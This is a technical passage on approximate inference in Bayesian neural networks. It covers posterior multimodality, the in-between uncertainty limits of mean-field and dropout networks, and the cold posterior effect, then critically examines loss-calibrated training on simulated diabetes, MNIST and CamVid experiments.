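The posterior over a network's weights has many peaks, and some are exact copies of each other. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged, so an approximation can cover only one of the copies without changing the predictions. Missing a peak matters when the networks there make different predictions, as in the earlier example, where the networks in the missing tenth of the posterior predicted a high risk of disease for the patient.

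In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) sampled real posteriors with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), an algorithm that uses gradients to make long moves through weight space. In a two-dimensional slice through three samples from a single run, each sample appeared to lie on a separate peak. A Gaussian has only one peak, and Izmailov and colleagues expect a single-Gaussian approximation to miss many good networks.

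Missing part of the weight space did less harm to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). Runs from different starting points settled in different regions for some of the weights but made similar predictions. A standard diagnostic, which compares variation between runs with variation within them, was close to its ideal value for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and for 98% on a set of film reviews. A single run evidently samples networks that differ enough to represent most of the uncertainty in the predictions.

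### Uncertainty between clusters of data

A network trained on two separate clusters of data should be less certain about inputs that lie between them. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove that common approximations cannot always represent this extra uncertainty. Their theorems apply to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged.

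If two inputs lie on a line through the origin, on opposite sides of it, a mean-field Gaussian limits the output variance between them. At any point on the line that is closer to the origin than both inputs, the variance is at most the sum of the variances at the two inputs. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.1 at each input, it is at most about 0.14 at that point. Monte Carlo dropout is even more restrictive when it does not drop inputs, because the variance anywhere on a line segment is then at most the larger of the variances at its ends.

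The reason lies in the independence of the output weights. With the first layer fixed, the variance of the output is

Var(f(x)) = Σ Var(vᵢ) aᵢ(x)² + Var(b), summed over the hidden units i

where vᵢ is the weight from unit i to the output, aᵢ(x) is the unit's activation and b is a constant added to the output. Each squared activation is a convex function of x, so their sum cannot rise in the middle of a segment and fall at both ends. Correlated output weights would add covariance terms, which can be negative and so allow a rise in the middle. Randomness in the first layer loosens the limit for mean-field networks but does not remove it. Because the theorems cover every distribution in each family, a better optimiser or a different prior cannot solve the problem.

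Foong and colleagues also checked that the exact posterior does not share this limitation. On a two-dimensional dataset with two clusters, they ran HMC on a network with 50 hidden units and computed the Gaussian process that the network approaches as its width grows. The two methods gave similar predictions, which were much less certain between the clusters than near them. Predictions from the mean-field and dropout networks were as confident between the clusters as at the data.

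The theorems do not apply to deeper networks. With two hidden layers, both families can match any continuous mean and variance function as closely as desired. In practice, maximising the ELBO did not find such solutions. The standard deviation between the clusters was often about ten times too small, and adding layers did not help. When Foong and colleagues started training from an approximation with the right uncertainty, further training removed that uncertainty, so the objective is at least part of the cause.

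A tenfold error in the predicted standard deviation can reverse a decision. If the mean prediction is one unit below a danger limit, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 gives a 16% chance of exceeding the limit. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the chance is practically zero.

*'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the standard training and test splits of popular regression datasets do not adequately test uncertainty between clusters of data. It also reports that a linearised Laplace approximation, which treats the network as linear in its weights near their trained values, did far better between clusters than mean-field inference. However, the Laplace approximation was harder to scale to large networks.

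### Wide networks that revert to the prior

Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, prove that nonlinear networks can behave much like the 1,024-weight regression. For regression with Gaussian noise and an odd activation function (φ(−a) = −φ(a), as with tanh), the predictions of the best mean-field approximation converge to those of the prior as the layers become wider, whatever the training data. This does not happen with the exact posterior.

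The argument begins with the ELBO. The prior is itself a mean-field distribution, so the best q must have an ELBO at least as high as the prior's. This puts a ceiling on the divergence of q from the prior, and the ceiling does not rise with the width. The divergence includes half the sum of the squared mean weights, so the ceiling also limits how far the means can move from zero in total, however many weights there are. Finally, with an odd activation function, the random parts of the hidden units average to zero, and only the mean weights can shift the average output. For a network with one hidden layer of M units, D inputs and no constant added to the output, this gives

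|average output at x| ≤ (2/√M) (1 + ‖x‖/√D) KL(q || prior)

The right-hand side shrinks to zero as M grows. A collapsed network has the same average prediction for every input, so it is of little use for deciding which patients to treat.

The bounds are too loose to prove a collapse at commonly used widths, but Coker and colleagues observed one at widths much smaller than the bounds require. When they trained networks on two observations, −1 and +1, the average prediction stayed within roughly 0.01 of the prior mean of zero beyond a width of about 1,000. For ReLU, which is not an odd function, they constructed a dataset on which very wide networks do not collapse. Even so, wider ReLU networks fitted the data worse on every dataset they tried.

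One remedy reduces the influence of the prior by dividing the ELBO's divergence term by the number of hidden units, N. *Law of Large Numbers for Bayesian two-layer Neural Network* (Descours, Huix and colleagues, 2023) proves that in two-layer regression networks, the data and the prior then both keep their influence as N grows. *Central Limit Theorem for Bayesian Neural Network trained with Variational Inference* (Descours, Huix and colleagues, 2024) describes how networks of finite width fluctuate around the large-N limit. However, dividing the divergence term by N has the same effect on the best q as raising the likelihood to the power N, so q approximates a sharper distribution than the model's posterior.

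### Comparing approximations with long sampling runs

Izmailov and colleagues used HMC as a reference to find out how far practical methods are from the posterior. They ran it three times on 512 specialised processors, for a 20-layer network trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. Each sample took 70,248 gradient steps over the whole training set, and the three runs together used as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data. After discarding the initial samples, they had 720 left.

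The table compares other methods with HMC. Agreement is the percentage of test images for which a method and HMC predict the same label. Total variation is the largest difference between their probabilities for any group of classes, averaged over the images. The first row compares one HMC run with the other two, which indicates how much disagreement comes from sampling alone.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Agreement with HMC (%) | Total variation | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
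|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one run against the other two | 89.6 | 94.0 | 0.074 | 70.9 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC, cyclical step size | 89.6 | 92.7 | 0.099 | 76.4 |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics | 89.3 | 91.5 | 0.110 | 78.8 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5 | 91.5 | 0.115 | 77.0 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5 | 88.8 | 0.136 | 75.4 |
| Single network | 83.4 | 85.5 | 0.190 | 71.0 |

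The two stochastic-gradient methods are samplers that need less computation because they use small batches of data. The ensemble averages the predictions of separately trained networks. Many researchers do not regard it as Bayesian, but it was closer to HMC than mean-field inference was.

If all mistakes are equally bad, the decision changes whenever the chosen label changes. The mean-field network chose a different label from HMC for about 11% of images, while separate HMC runs differed from each other on 6%. When some mistakes are worse than others, the comparison with HMC is less informative, because the average total variation of 0.136, though large compared with a decision threshold of 0.05, doesn't measure how often the relevant probability crosses that threshold.

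HMC is an imperfect reference because nobody can prove that it has explored the whole posterior. Izmailov and colleagues found signs of incomplete exploration in the weights but not in the predictions.

The last column is evidence that a better approximation does not always lead to better decisions. On images with added noise, blur and other corruptions, HMC had the lowest accuracy of all the methods, 4.5 percentage points below mean-field inference.

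### When a sharper posterior predicts better

*How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) had already raised a more general doubt. It compared the posterior with sharpened versions of it,

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

where T is called the temperature. T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and lower values concentrate the probability around the most probable weights. Using careful Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling, the paper found that the ordinary posterior predicted systematically worse than a single conventionally trained network, while a temperature far below 1 improved predictions significantly. Researchers call this the cold posterior effect. If it reflects the true posterior, a more accurate approximation could make decisions worse.

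Izmailov and colleagues traced most of the effect to data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of images. When they switched augmentation off in the 2020 paper's code, the effect disappeared. In their HMC runs on film reviews, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood of the temperatures they tried. They suggest that augmentation in effect gives the network more data than the likelihood accounts for, so sharpening the posterior somewhat may be reasonable. Nabarro and colleagues found in 2022 that the effect can persist even when the model treats augmentation in a principled Bayesian way. Other proposed causes include unsuitable priors, and likelihoods that ignore how people select and clean image datasets.

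Approximate inference alone can also produce the effect. Odgers and colleagues show this for linear regression with the right prior and likelihood and no augmentation. Fitting a mean-field Gaussian to the posterior at temperature T multiplies all the Gaussian's variances by T. In the two-weight example, T = 0.53 lowers the variance of the difference from 0.38 to the correct 0.2, so the operator makes the right decision about the difference. It also lowers the variance of the sum to 0.2, which should be 3.8. T = 10 would correct the sum but make the variance of the difference 19 times too large.

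They found the same conflict in regressions on real datasets, using 500 fixed nonlinear features. The mean-field predictions were closest to the exact ones at temperatures below 1 for test inputs that resembled the training data, and at higher temperatures, often above 1, for inputs that did not.

Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested how much the cold posterior effect depends on the inference method. They trained networks on three image datasets without data augmentation, using four families of priors and temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth. The choice of prior made little difference. Mean-field methods showed a pronounced effect, so augmentation cannot be its only cause in such networks. The effect was weaker for methods that train a group of networks together and push them apart, and these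 methods also predicted better. The two mean-field methods, Bayes by Backprop and the newer IVON, performed worst overall, even at their best temperatures.

Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the inference method first and then tuning the temperature on validation data. Their tuning was limited, and they selected training settings by accuracy. Accuracy depends only on which label is most probable, so other settings might work better for a treatment threshold of 0.05.

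### Errors that persist over repeated decisions

In some applications, a decision also determines what data the model receives next. One is active learning, which uses the model's predictions to choose which examples people label. Foong and colleagues tested it on a dataset about naval propulsion systems with 14 input features and 11,934 examples. They started each model with five labelled examples, then added the example with the most uncertain prediction, 50 times. The table gives the error on test data after these additions, then the error when the 50 examples were chosen at random. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 1.

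| Model | 1 hidden layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference, infinite width | 0.04 / 0.12 | 0.04 / 0.13 | 0.04 / 0.15 | 0.05 / 0.16 |
| Mean-field | 0.94 / 0.15 | 0.46 / 0.23 | 0.35 / 0.28 | 0.31 / 0.32 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 / 0.22 | 0.36 / 0.35 | 0.38 / 0.43 | 0.45 / 0.47 |

Choosing examples by uncertainty rather than at random cut the error by about two-thirds with exact inference, but made it six times as large with a one-layer mean-field network. That network chose no examples from the clusters nearest the centre of the data and too many from those further out, as expected if it underestimated the uncertainty in between. Deeper networks did less badly, but none came close to the benefit of exact inference.

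In *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) study bandit problems, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, with unknown average rewards, and show that more rounds of choosing need not correct such errors. In each round, Thompson sampling draws one set of average rewards from the posterior and picks the arm that is best in that draw. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the truly best arm. With the exact posterior and standard assumptions, regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Phan and colleagues prove that with an approximate posterior, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even if the divergence between the approximate and exact posteriors is always small.

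Suppose arm 1 is better by 0.1 per round, but the posterior gives a probability of 0.9 that arm 2 is better. An agent whose approximation keeps only the part of the posterior favouring arm 2 always chooses arm 2. The approximation omits a tenth of the posterior, so KL(q || p) is 0.105, as in the patient example. If the gap between the arms is independent of arm 2's average reward under the prior, choosing arm 2 provides no information about the gap. The posterior probability then stays at 0.9 and the divergence at 0.105. The regret is 100 after 1,000 rounds and 1,000 after 10,000 rounds.

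A small KL(p || q) does not prevent linear regret either. Suppose the posterior puts nearly all its probability on arm 1 being better. An approximation that assigns 5% probability to arm 2 being better has a divergence of only −log 0.95, or about 0.051, but an algorithm that samples from it keeps choosing the worse arm in one round out of 20 on average.

Phan and colleagues constructed the approximations in their proofs to show what can happen when the divergence is small, and standard algorithms may not produce them. They also simulated a simpler error, where the approximation had the right means but the wrong spread. Arm 1 was slightly better, but the prior strongly favoured arm 2. Over 100 rounds, Thompson sampling mostly chose arm 2 when the posterior's standard deviations were multiplied by 0.3, and explored too much when they were multiplied by 4.5. Both had higher regret than exact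 Thompson sampling.

When KL(q || p) stays below some constant, occasional random choices solve the problem. One version picks a random arm with probability 1/t in round t, or about ten times in 10,000 rounds. Phan and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions on the rewards, the average loss per round then falls to zero, even if the constant is large. The random choices ensure that the posterior eventually concentrates on the best arm, and the limit on the divergence then forces the approximation to do the same. For example, once the posterior gives arm 2 only a 0.001 chance of being better, an approximation that always chose arm 2 would have a divergence of at least 6.9. A limit on KL(p || q) doesn't force the approximation to concentrate in this way, because it can keep giving arm 2 a 5% chance however certain the posterior becomes.

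## The 2018 training objective for Bayesian neural networks

Cobb and colleagues presented a version of loss calibration for neural networks at a 2018 workshop on deep learning theory. The 2011 experiment had refitted a Laplace approximation in every round, which is poorly suited to a network that learns from small batches. Cobb and colleagues instead wrote the utility into a loss that ordinary gradient steps can minimise. This loss is the usual one for a dropout network plus one extra term for each training example. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues note that such gradient updates work for any utility, as long as there is a finite list of decisions.

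### From one input to the whole training set

For a single input x, the starting point is the expected utility of label h with the weights fixed at w, written ũ(w, h) earlier and G(h | x, w) here. Training involves many inputs, so Cobb and colleagues give each training input xⱼ its own label hⱼ and multiply the gains:

G(H | X) = ∫ [Πⱼ G(hⱼ | xⱼ, w)] p(w | D) dw

Here H is the set of all chosen labels and X is the set of all training inputs. The 2018 paper justifies the product by assuming that, once the weights are fixed, the best label for an input depends on that input alone. This assumption lets one choose the labels separately, but it isn't a reason to multiply the utilities. A hospital, for example, would normally add up the utilities of its patients. Multiplying compounds small differences. If one setting of the weights has a gain of 0.9 per input and another has 0.8, the product for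 the first is larger by a factor of 1.27 with two inputs and about 130,000 with a hundred.

The integral is intractable, so Cobb and colleagues apply Jensen's inequality, as in the 2011 derivation, to get a lower bound on log G(H | X) for any approximation q. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and Bayes' theorem splits the posterior into likelihood, prior and evidence:

L(q, H) = ELBO(q) + Σⱼ E_q[log G(hⱼ | xⱼ, w)] − log p(D)

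The last term depends on neither q nor H, so it doesn't affect training. The remaining terms are the ordinary ELBO plus the expected log gain of the chosen labels. The gap between L and log G(H | X) is again the KL divergence from q to a utility-weighted posterior, which is now the posterior multiplied by the gains on all the training inputs.

In the 2011 experiment, the loss term was a single average over the test inputs and had little influence compared with the likelihood. The 2018 objective has one utility term per training input, as it does for the likelihood, so the utility's influence does not shrink as the data grow. The 2018 objective also uses only training inputs, so it doesn't require knowing the test inputs in advance.

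### The dropout version

With Monte Carlo dropout as the approximation, the quantity to minimise becomes

− Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, ŵᵢ) + ‖w‖² − Σᵢ log Σ_c u(hᵢ, c) p(c | xᵢ, ŵᵢ)

where ŵᵢ is the set of weights left after a random dropout mask, and constant factors are omitted. The first sum is the cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, and the second term is the usual penalty on large weights. The last sum is the new utility penalty. It becomes smaller when the network gives more probability to outcomes for which the chosen label hᵢ has high utility.

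For each batch of training examples, the algorithm alternates between choosing labels and changing weights:

1. Run each input through the network T times with different dropout masks.
2. For each input, choose the label hᵢ with the highest utility averaged over the T outputs.
3. Draw a new mask for each input, hold the labels fixed, and take one gradient step on the weights.

At test time, the network again makes several predictions with dropout on, and the user picks the label with the highest average utility. Training chooses labels by the same rule. That rule maximises expected utility, but the bound contains the expected logarithm of the gain, so choosing new labels can lower the bound.

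The logarithm also requires positive gains, so Cobb and colleagues add a constant to the utilities where necessary. The paper contains two slips that an implementation needs to correct. The printed algorithm adds the gradient of the loss to the weights instead of subtracting it, and the formula for the shifted utility omits the utility itself.

The gradient shows what the penalty does. Let z_c be the network's raw score for class c, before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities p_c. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to z_c is p_c − 1 for the recorded class and p_c for every other class. For the utility penalty it is

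p_c − t_c, where t_c = p_c u(h, c) / G(h | x, w)

The numbers t_c are nonnegative and add up to one, so a gradient step on the penalty has the same effect as a cross-entropy step with t in place of the recorded label. This step raises the scores of classes for which h has above-average utility and lowers the others.

If a correct label has utility 1 and a wrong one has utility 0, t puts all its weight on h, and the network trains on its own predictions as if they were true labels, which is called self-training. If h has the same utility whatever the true label is, t equals p and the penalty has no effect on the network.

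### A patient with three possible diagnoses

In Cobb and colleagues' made-up diabetes example, the utilities are as follows.

| Diagnosis | Truly healthy | Truly mild | Truly severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Mild | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Severe | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

Suppose the network gives a patient probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of being healthy, mildly ill and severely ill. The diagnosis "healthy" has a gain of 0.7 × 2.0 + 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.0 = 1.60. The gain is 1.37 for "mild" and 1.25 for "severe", so the algorithm chooses "healthy".

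For another patient, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The gain is 1.20 for "healthy", 1.39 for "mild" and 1.43 for "severe". The algorithm chooses "severe", although "healthy" is the most probable state, because calling a severely ill patient healthy has a utility of zero.

With these labels fixed, the penalty makes the network more confident in each of them. For the patient labelled "healthy", the target t is 0.875, 0.125 and 0, so a gradient step raises the score for "healthy" and lowers the other two. For the patient labelled "severe", t is about 0.38, 0.20 and 0.42, so a step raises the score for "severe", lowers the score for "healthy" by a similar amount and hardly changes "mild".

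The recorded diagnosis can outweigh this effect. If the training data list the second patient as healthy, the cross-entropy pushes the score for "healthy" up by 0.50 per unit of step size, while the penalty pushes it down by about 0.12. But if many patients have the same test results and different diagnoses, the cross-entropy's pushes partly cancel, while the penalty pushes in the same direction for every patient.

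### The difference from a weighted cross-entropy

A more common way to make some errors count more is to multiply each example's cross-entropy by a weight for its recorded class. Cobb and colleagues object that this changes the assumed noise in the labels. If severe cases have a weight of 2, a healthy patient wrongly recorded as severe also counts twice, so training pushes the network harder to reproduce the mistake. Their objective gives every recorded label a weight of 1.

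Class weights are also cruder than utilities. Three classes have three weights but nine utilities, so weights cannot represent that calling a severely ill patient "mild" is much less harmful than calling the patient "healthy". The weights need tuning too, and it is not always clear which values will maximise expected utility.

Weighting changes the probabilities in a predictable way. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) proves that if the true probability of the positive class is η and its weight is ρ, the weighted cross-entropy is lowest at

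ρη / (1 − η + ρη)

A weight of 19 turns a 5% risk of disease into 50%. The doctor with a treatment threshold of 0.05 could therefore train with that weight and treat whenever the output is above 0.5. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) considers a weight of 99, for which the formula turns 5% into 84%. These outputs can lead to good decisions, but they are not probabilities of disease.

Cobb and colleagues' weighted baseline for the diabetes example risks counting the harm of a wrong diagnosis twice, because it trains with class weights of 1, 2 and 2 and then chooses the diagnosis by expected utility. For a patient whose true probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the ideal weighted network would output about 0.54, 0.31 and 0.15. With these outputs, "mild" has a higher expected utility than "healthy", 1.46 against 1.38. Under the true probabilities, choosing "mild" loses 0.23, even if the network has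 not overfitted. Dividing each output by its class weight and rescaling so that they add up to one would recover the true probabilities and the right diagnosis. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes the general point that, given the right probabilities, preferences should be taken into account after training.

However, the argument about label noise does not fully distinguish the two methods. McAlinn and Takanashi give a test for whether a loss corresponds to any probabilistic model of the data. In classification, the sum of e^(−loss) over the possible labels must be the same for every setting of the network's weights. With class weights of 1, 2 and 2, the sum is 0.7 + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.75 when the network outputs the first patient's probabilities and 0.63 when it outputs the second's, so the weighted cross-entropy does not correspond to any model of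 label noise.

The loss-calibrated objective fails the same test. For a fixed label h, its total is the gain of h, which for "healthy" is 1.60 with the first patient's probabilities and 1.20 with the second's. The likelihood term is intact, but the q that the whole objective produces no longer approximates a belief about the weights. Cobb (2019) develops the method further in a doctoral thesis, *The Practicalities of Scaling Bayesian Neural Networks to Real-World Applications*. Cobb accepts that Bayesian decision theory normally keeps utility and prediction separate, but defends combining them when the predictive distribution may not otherwise suit the task. In *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks*, Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) find it conceptually unappealing to change a posterior because the utility has changed. They also point out that every new utility requires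 new inference, which often takes a lot of computation.

Class weights can also lose their effect in large networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights affect a deep network early in training but gradually lose influence if the network can separate the classes in its training data. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same on CIFAR-10. The gradient formula suggests that the utility penalty would fade as well, because when a network gives a training example's recorded label a probability close to 1, it normally chooses that label, and t and p become almost identical.

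### What a higher bound guarantees

Cobb and colleagues write that, for asymmetric utilities, "we ensure that our approximation achieves higher utility than traditional methods". The derivation shows only that L never exceeds log G(H | X), so training can raise L by narrowing the gap between the two without raising the gain. G(H | X) is also a product of gains over the training inputs, whereas regret concerns the decisions people later make with the network.

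As in loss-EM, the added term scores the chosen labels using the model's own probabilities, not the recorded diagnoses. Training can therefore reduce the penalty either by choosing better labels or by changing the probabilities so that the existing labels score better.

A simple case shows the difference between the two. Suppose a very large number of patients have identical test results, and 50% of them are healthy, 20% mildly ill and 30% severely ill. Suppose also that the network is flexible enough to output any probabilities, the data outweigh the prior entirely, and dropout noise is negligible. With ordinary training, the network then learns the true frequencies, so the user chooses "severe", which has the highest expected utility (1.43), and the regret is already zero.

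With the utility penalty and a fixed label h, the loss is lowest when

p_c = f_c / (2 − u(h, c) / G)

where f_c is the true frequency of class c and G is the gain of h under the network's probabilities. Solving this for each label gives three possible end points.

| Label during training | Learned probabilities: healthy, mild, severe | Average loss | Gain under the learned probabilities | True expected utility |
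|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.689 | 1.55 | 1.20 |
| Mild | 0.42, 0.31, 0.27 | 0.672 | 1.48 | 1.39 |
| Severe | 0.39, 0.18, 0.43 | 0.634 | 1.54 | 1.43 |

In every row, the label used during training is also the best one under the learned probabilities, so the algorithm never changes it. If the network classifies these patients as healthy early in training, it continues to do so, at a regret of 0.23 per patient. Loss-EM could keep its first choice in the same way. Here even unlimited data do not correct the mistake, because each new patient adds a term to both the penalty and the cross-entropy.

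The safeguard suggested for loss-EM, comparing the bounds reached from each starting label, can select the worst diagnosis. It would correctly select "severe" in the table, since the lowest loss corresponds to the highest bound. But if the frequencies were 54%, 20% and 26%, it would select "healthy", which has an average loss of 0.623, compared with 0.635 for "severe". "Severe" would still be the best diagnosis, with a true expected utility of 1.39, and "healthy" the worst, with 1.28.

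This happens because "healthy" has the widest range of utilities, from 0 to 2, while "severe" ranges only from 1.1 to 2. Changing the probabilities can therefore raise the apparent gain of "healthy" more, and it rises from 1.28 under the true frequencies to 1.59 under the learned ones. As a result, the method can favour the catastrophic diagnosis it was meant to guard against.

*Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation* (Plummer, 2026) defines an approximation as adequate for a tolerance ε if a decision that is best under the approximation has a regret of at most ε under the exact posterior. In the table, the "severe" solution is adequate at a tolerance of zero, although it overstates the probability of severe illness by 13 percentage points. The "healthy" solution is adequate only at a tolerance of 0.23 or more. Checking adequacy requires the exact posterior, or in this example the true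 frequencies, and the training objective contains no comparison with either.

These patients are a hard test for loss calibration, since ordinary training already leads to the best diagnosis. Cobb and colleagues were thinking of other cases, where the approximation is poor in places that matter for the utility. A small network, for instance, has to make some errors, and the penalty might move them to patients for whom they do less harm, though the bound does not guarantee this.

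## What the 2018 experiments measured

Cobb and colleagues tested their objective on simulated patients, handwritten digits and street scenes. In each experiment, they compared three dropout networks trained with different losses: ordinary cross-entropy, cross-entropy with class weights, and the loss-calibrated objective. All three chose labels by expected utility at test time, so any difference between them came from training. None of the experiments measured regret, so a higher test utility could mean that calibration corrected a poor approximation, or that it helped for another reason, such as resistance to wrong labels.

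### Simulated diabetes patients

Each simulated patient has three blood-sugar readings. A high first reading suggests that the patient is healthy, a high second reading mildly ill, and a high third reading severely ill. The training set has 150 patients, some recorded with the wrong diagnosis. The networks have one hidden layer of 20 units. The utilities are the same as in the earlier example, where calling a severely ill patient healthy has a utility of 0.

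All three networks avoided calling ill patients healthy, which is explained by the decision rule they share rather than by their training losses. The standard and weighted networks often diagnosed healthy patients as mildly ill, a milder mistake that loses 0.8 of utility per patient. The calibrated network made this mistake less often. It had the highest average utility, followed by the standard network and then the weighted one. The 2018 paper gives this ranking but not the utilities, and it mentions no repeated runs.

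The weighted network came last, which Cobb and colleagues attribute to overfitting to wrongly recorded diagnoses. The double counting described earlier, through both the class weights and the decision rule, would also produce this pattern. When they moved the test results gradually from healthy to mildly ill, the weighted network diagnosed a patient as healthy only if the results were extremely clear. Double counting would be expected to cause such over-caution, and they write that the overfitting itself is not visible in their plot.

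### Handwritten digits with clean and corrupted labels

The second experiment uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 2,500 training images and 10,000 test images. A correct label has a utility of 1, incorrectly labelling an image "3" or "8" has a utility of 0.3, and any other wrong label has a utility of 0. The best choice for an unclear image is therefore often "3" or "8". Even if the image is almost certainly not a 3, the label "3" has an expected utility of about 0.3, while a digit other than 3 or 8 with a probability of 0.25 has an expected utility of 0.25.

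Cobb and colleagues replaced the labels of 0%, 10%, 25% or 50% of the training images with random digits and left the test labels correct. They used networks with a single hidden layer and repeated every run with ten random seeds. The layer had 20 to 100 units in the version of the experiments in Cobb's 2019 thesis.

With clean labels, the three kinds of training gave similar utility at every network size. This counts against one of the main arguments for loss-calibrated training, that it leads a network too small to get everything right to make less harmful errors. If any networks showed this effect, those with 20 hidden units should have.

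With 50% of the labels corrupted, the calibrated networks had the highest utility, and their advantage shrank as the share of corrupted labels fell. The advantage was modest even at 50% corruption, where the average utilities of all the networks, regardless of size and training, lie between about 0.875 and 0.92 in the thesis's plot.

The weighted baseline differs between the 2018 paper and Cobb's thesis. In the paper, digits 3 and 8 had larger weights than the others, and at 50% corruption the weighted networks did worse than the standard ones. For the thesis, Cobb chose the weights by grid search, which gave 0.7 for digits 3 and 8 and 1 for the rest. Tuning thus gave 3 and 8 less weight, presumably because the decision rule already favours them, even though larger weights would seem to fit the utilities better. The calibrated networks still did better than this tuned baseline.

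### How the penalty can offset label noise

The objective helped only with corrupted labels, perhaps because training on them makes a standard network underconfident. When half of the labels are redrawn at random, a clear image of a 7 keeps the label "7" with probability 0.55, since one redrawn label in ten happens to be right. A standard network that learns these frequencies perfectly gives "7" a probability of only 0.55 on a clear test image, even though the test labels are correct.

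Underconfidence leads to poor decisions here because it makes "3" and "8" look attractive. Suppose the true probabilities for an unclear image are 0.5 for a 7, 0.4 for a 9 and 0.1 for a 3. The best label is "7", with an expected utility of 0.5 against 0.37 for "3". After training on the corrupted labels, the network instead gives these digits probabilities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10, with 0.05 for each remaining digit. The expected utility of "7" now appears to be only 0.30, while that of "3" is still 0.37, so the network's user picks "3" and loses 0.13 in expected utility.

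The utility penalty makes the network more confident in whatever label it has chosen. If that label is a digit other than 3 or 8 and recorded labels agree with it a fraction f of the time, a flexible network minimises the combined loss by giving it a probability of

(1 + f) / 2

This is the result of adding a second copy of every training image, labeled with the network's own choice. The probability of "7" rises from 0.55 to 0.775 for the clear image and from 0.30 to 0.65 for the unclear one, which the user labels correctly. But if training had settled on "3" for the unclear image, the penalty would have reinforced that choice, as it did with the wrong diagnoses in the earlier example.

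A test in Cobb's thesis fits this account. Cobb varied the constant added to every utility (the utility offset) from about 0.00001 to 1. The calibrated network's advantage over the standard network was stable for very small offsets and shrank towards zero as the offset grew. With an offset of 0.0001, the value used in the main experiment, a correct label has about 10,000 times the utility of a wrong one. With an offset of 1, it has only twice as much. In the calculation above, the probability of the clear 7 would be 0.775 with a negligible offset, 0.76 with an offset of 0.1 and 0.68 with an offset of 1.

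If this explanation is right, the gain on MNIST comes from a mismatch between training and test labels and has little to do with errors in the approximate posterior. The mismatch would also be a problem for the exact posterior of the same model.

### Street scenes from a car

The largest experiment uses CamVid, a set of images from a camera in a moving car, in which every pixel has one of 12 labels. CamVid has 367 images for training, 101 for validation and 233 for testing, each 360 by 480 pixels. The network is a Bayesian version of SegNet-Basic, with nine convolutional layers and dropout in the middle of the network.

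A correct label has a utility of 0.8. A wrong label has a utility of 0.4 if it is "car", "pedestrian" or "cyclist", 0 if it is "sky" or "building", and 0.2 otherwise. Confusing a pedestrian with a cyclist counts as correct. With these utilities, the decision rule can be very cautious. If a pixel has probabilities of 0.45 for building, 0.30 for tree, 0.20 for sky and 0.05 for pedestrian, the expected utilities of these labels are 0.36, 0.38, 0.16 and 0.42, so the best label is "pedestrian".

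The weighted baseline gives larger weights to rarer classes to correct for imbalance in the data. These weights do not come from the utilities, but pedestrians and cyclists are rare enough to benefit from them.

Cobb and colleagues scored each network twice, once with the most probable label for every pixel and once with the label with the highest expected utility. The 2018 paper has no error bars for CamVid. The spread shown here comes from the thesis, which repeats the same averages but does not state the number of runs.

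| Measure and decision rule | Standard | Weighted | Loss-calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility, most probable label | 0.619 ± 0.007 | 0.633 ± 0.010 | 0.652 ± 0.002 |
| Utility, highest expected utility | 0.676 ± 0.003 | 0.682 ± 0.009 | 0.685 ± 0.003 |
| Accuracy (%), most probable label | 81.1 ± 0.6 | 82.1 ± 1.4 | 82.5 ± 0.4 |
| Accuracy (%), highest expected utility | 78.1 ± 0.9 | 79.6 ± 2.0 | 81.8 ± 0.2 |

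Changing only the decision rule, which needs no retraining, raised the standard network's utility by 0.057, from 0.619 to 0.676. Changing the training as well added 0.009. The decision rule accounts for 86% of the total improvement of 0.066.

How much of the gain comes from calibrated training and how much from the decision rule depends on which change is made first. For someone who keeps choosing the most probable label, calibrated training adds 0.033, and changing the decision rule then adds another 0.033. But anyone who has written down a utility function can also use it to choose labels, so 0.009 is the better estimate of what calibrated training adds in practice. If the spreads are standard deviations over independent runs, that gain is about twice the standard deviation of the difference between two runs. The calibrated network's lead over the weighted one is 0.003, much smaller than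 the weighted network's spread of 0.009.

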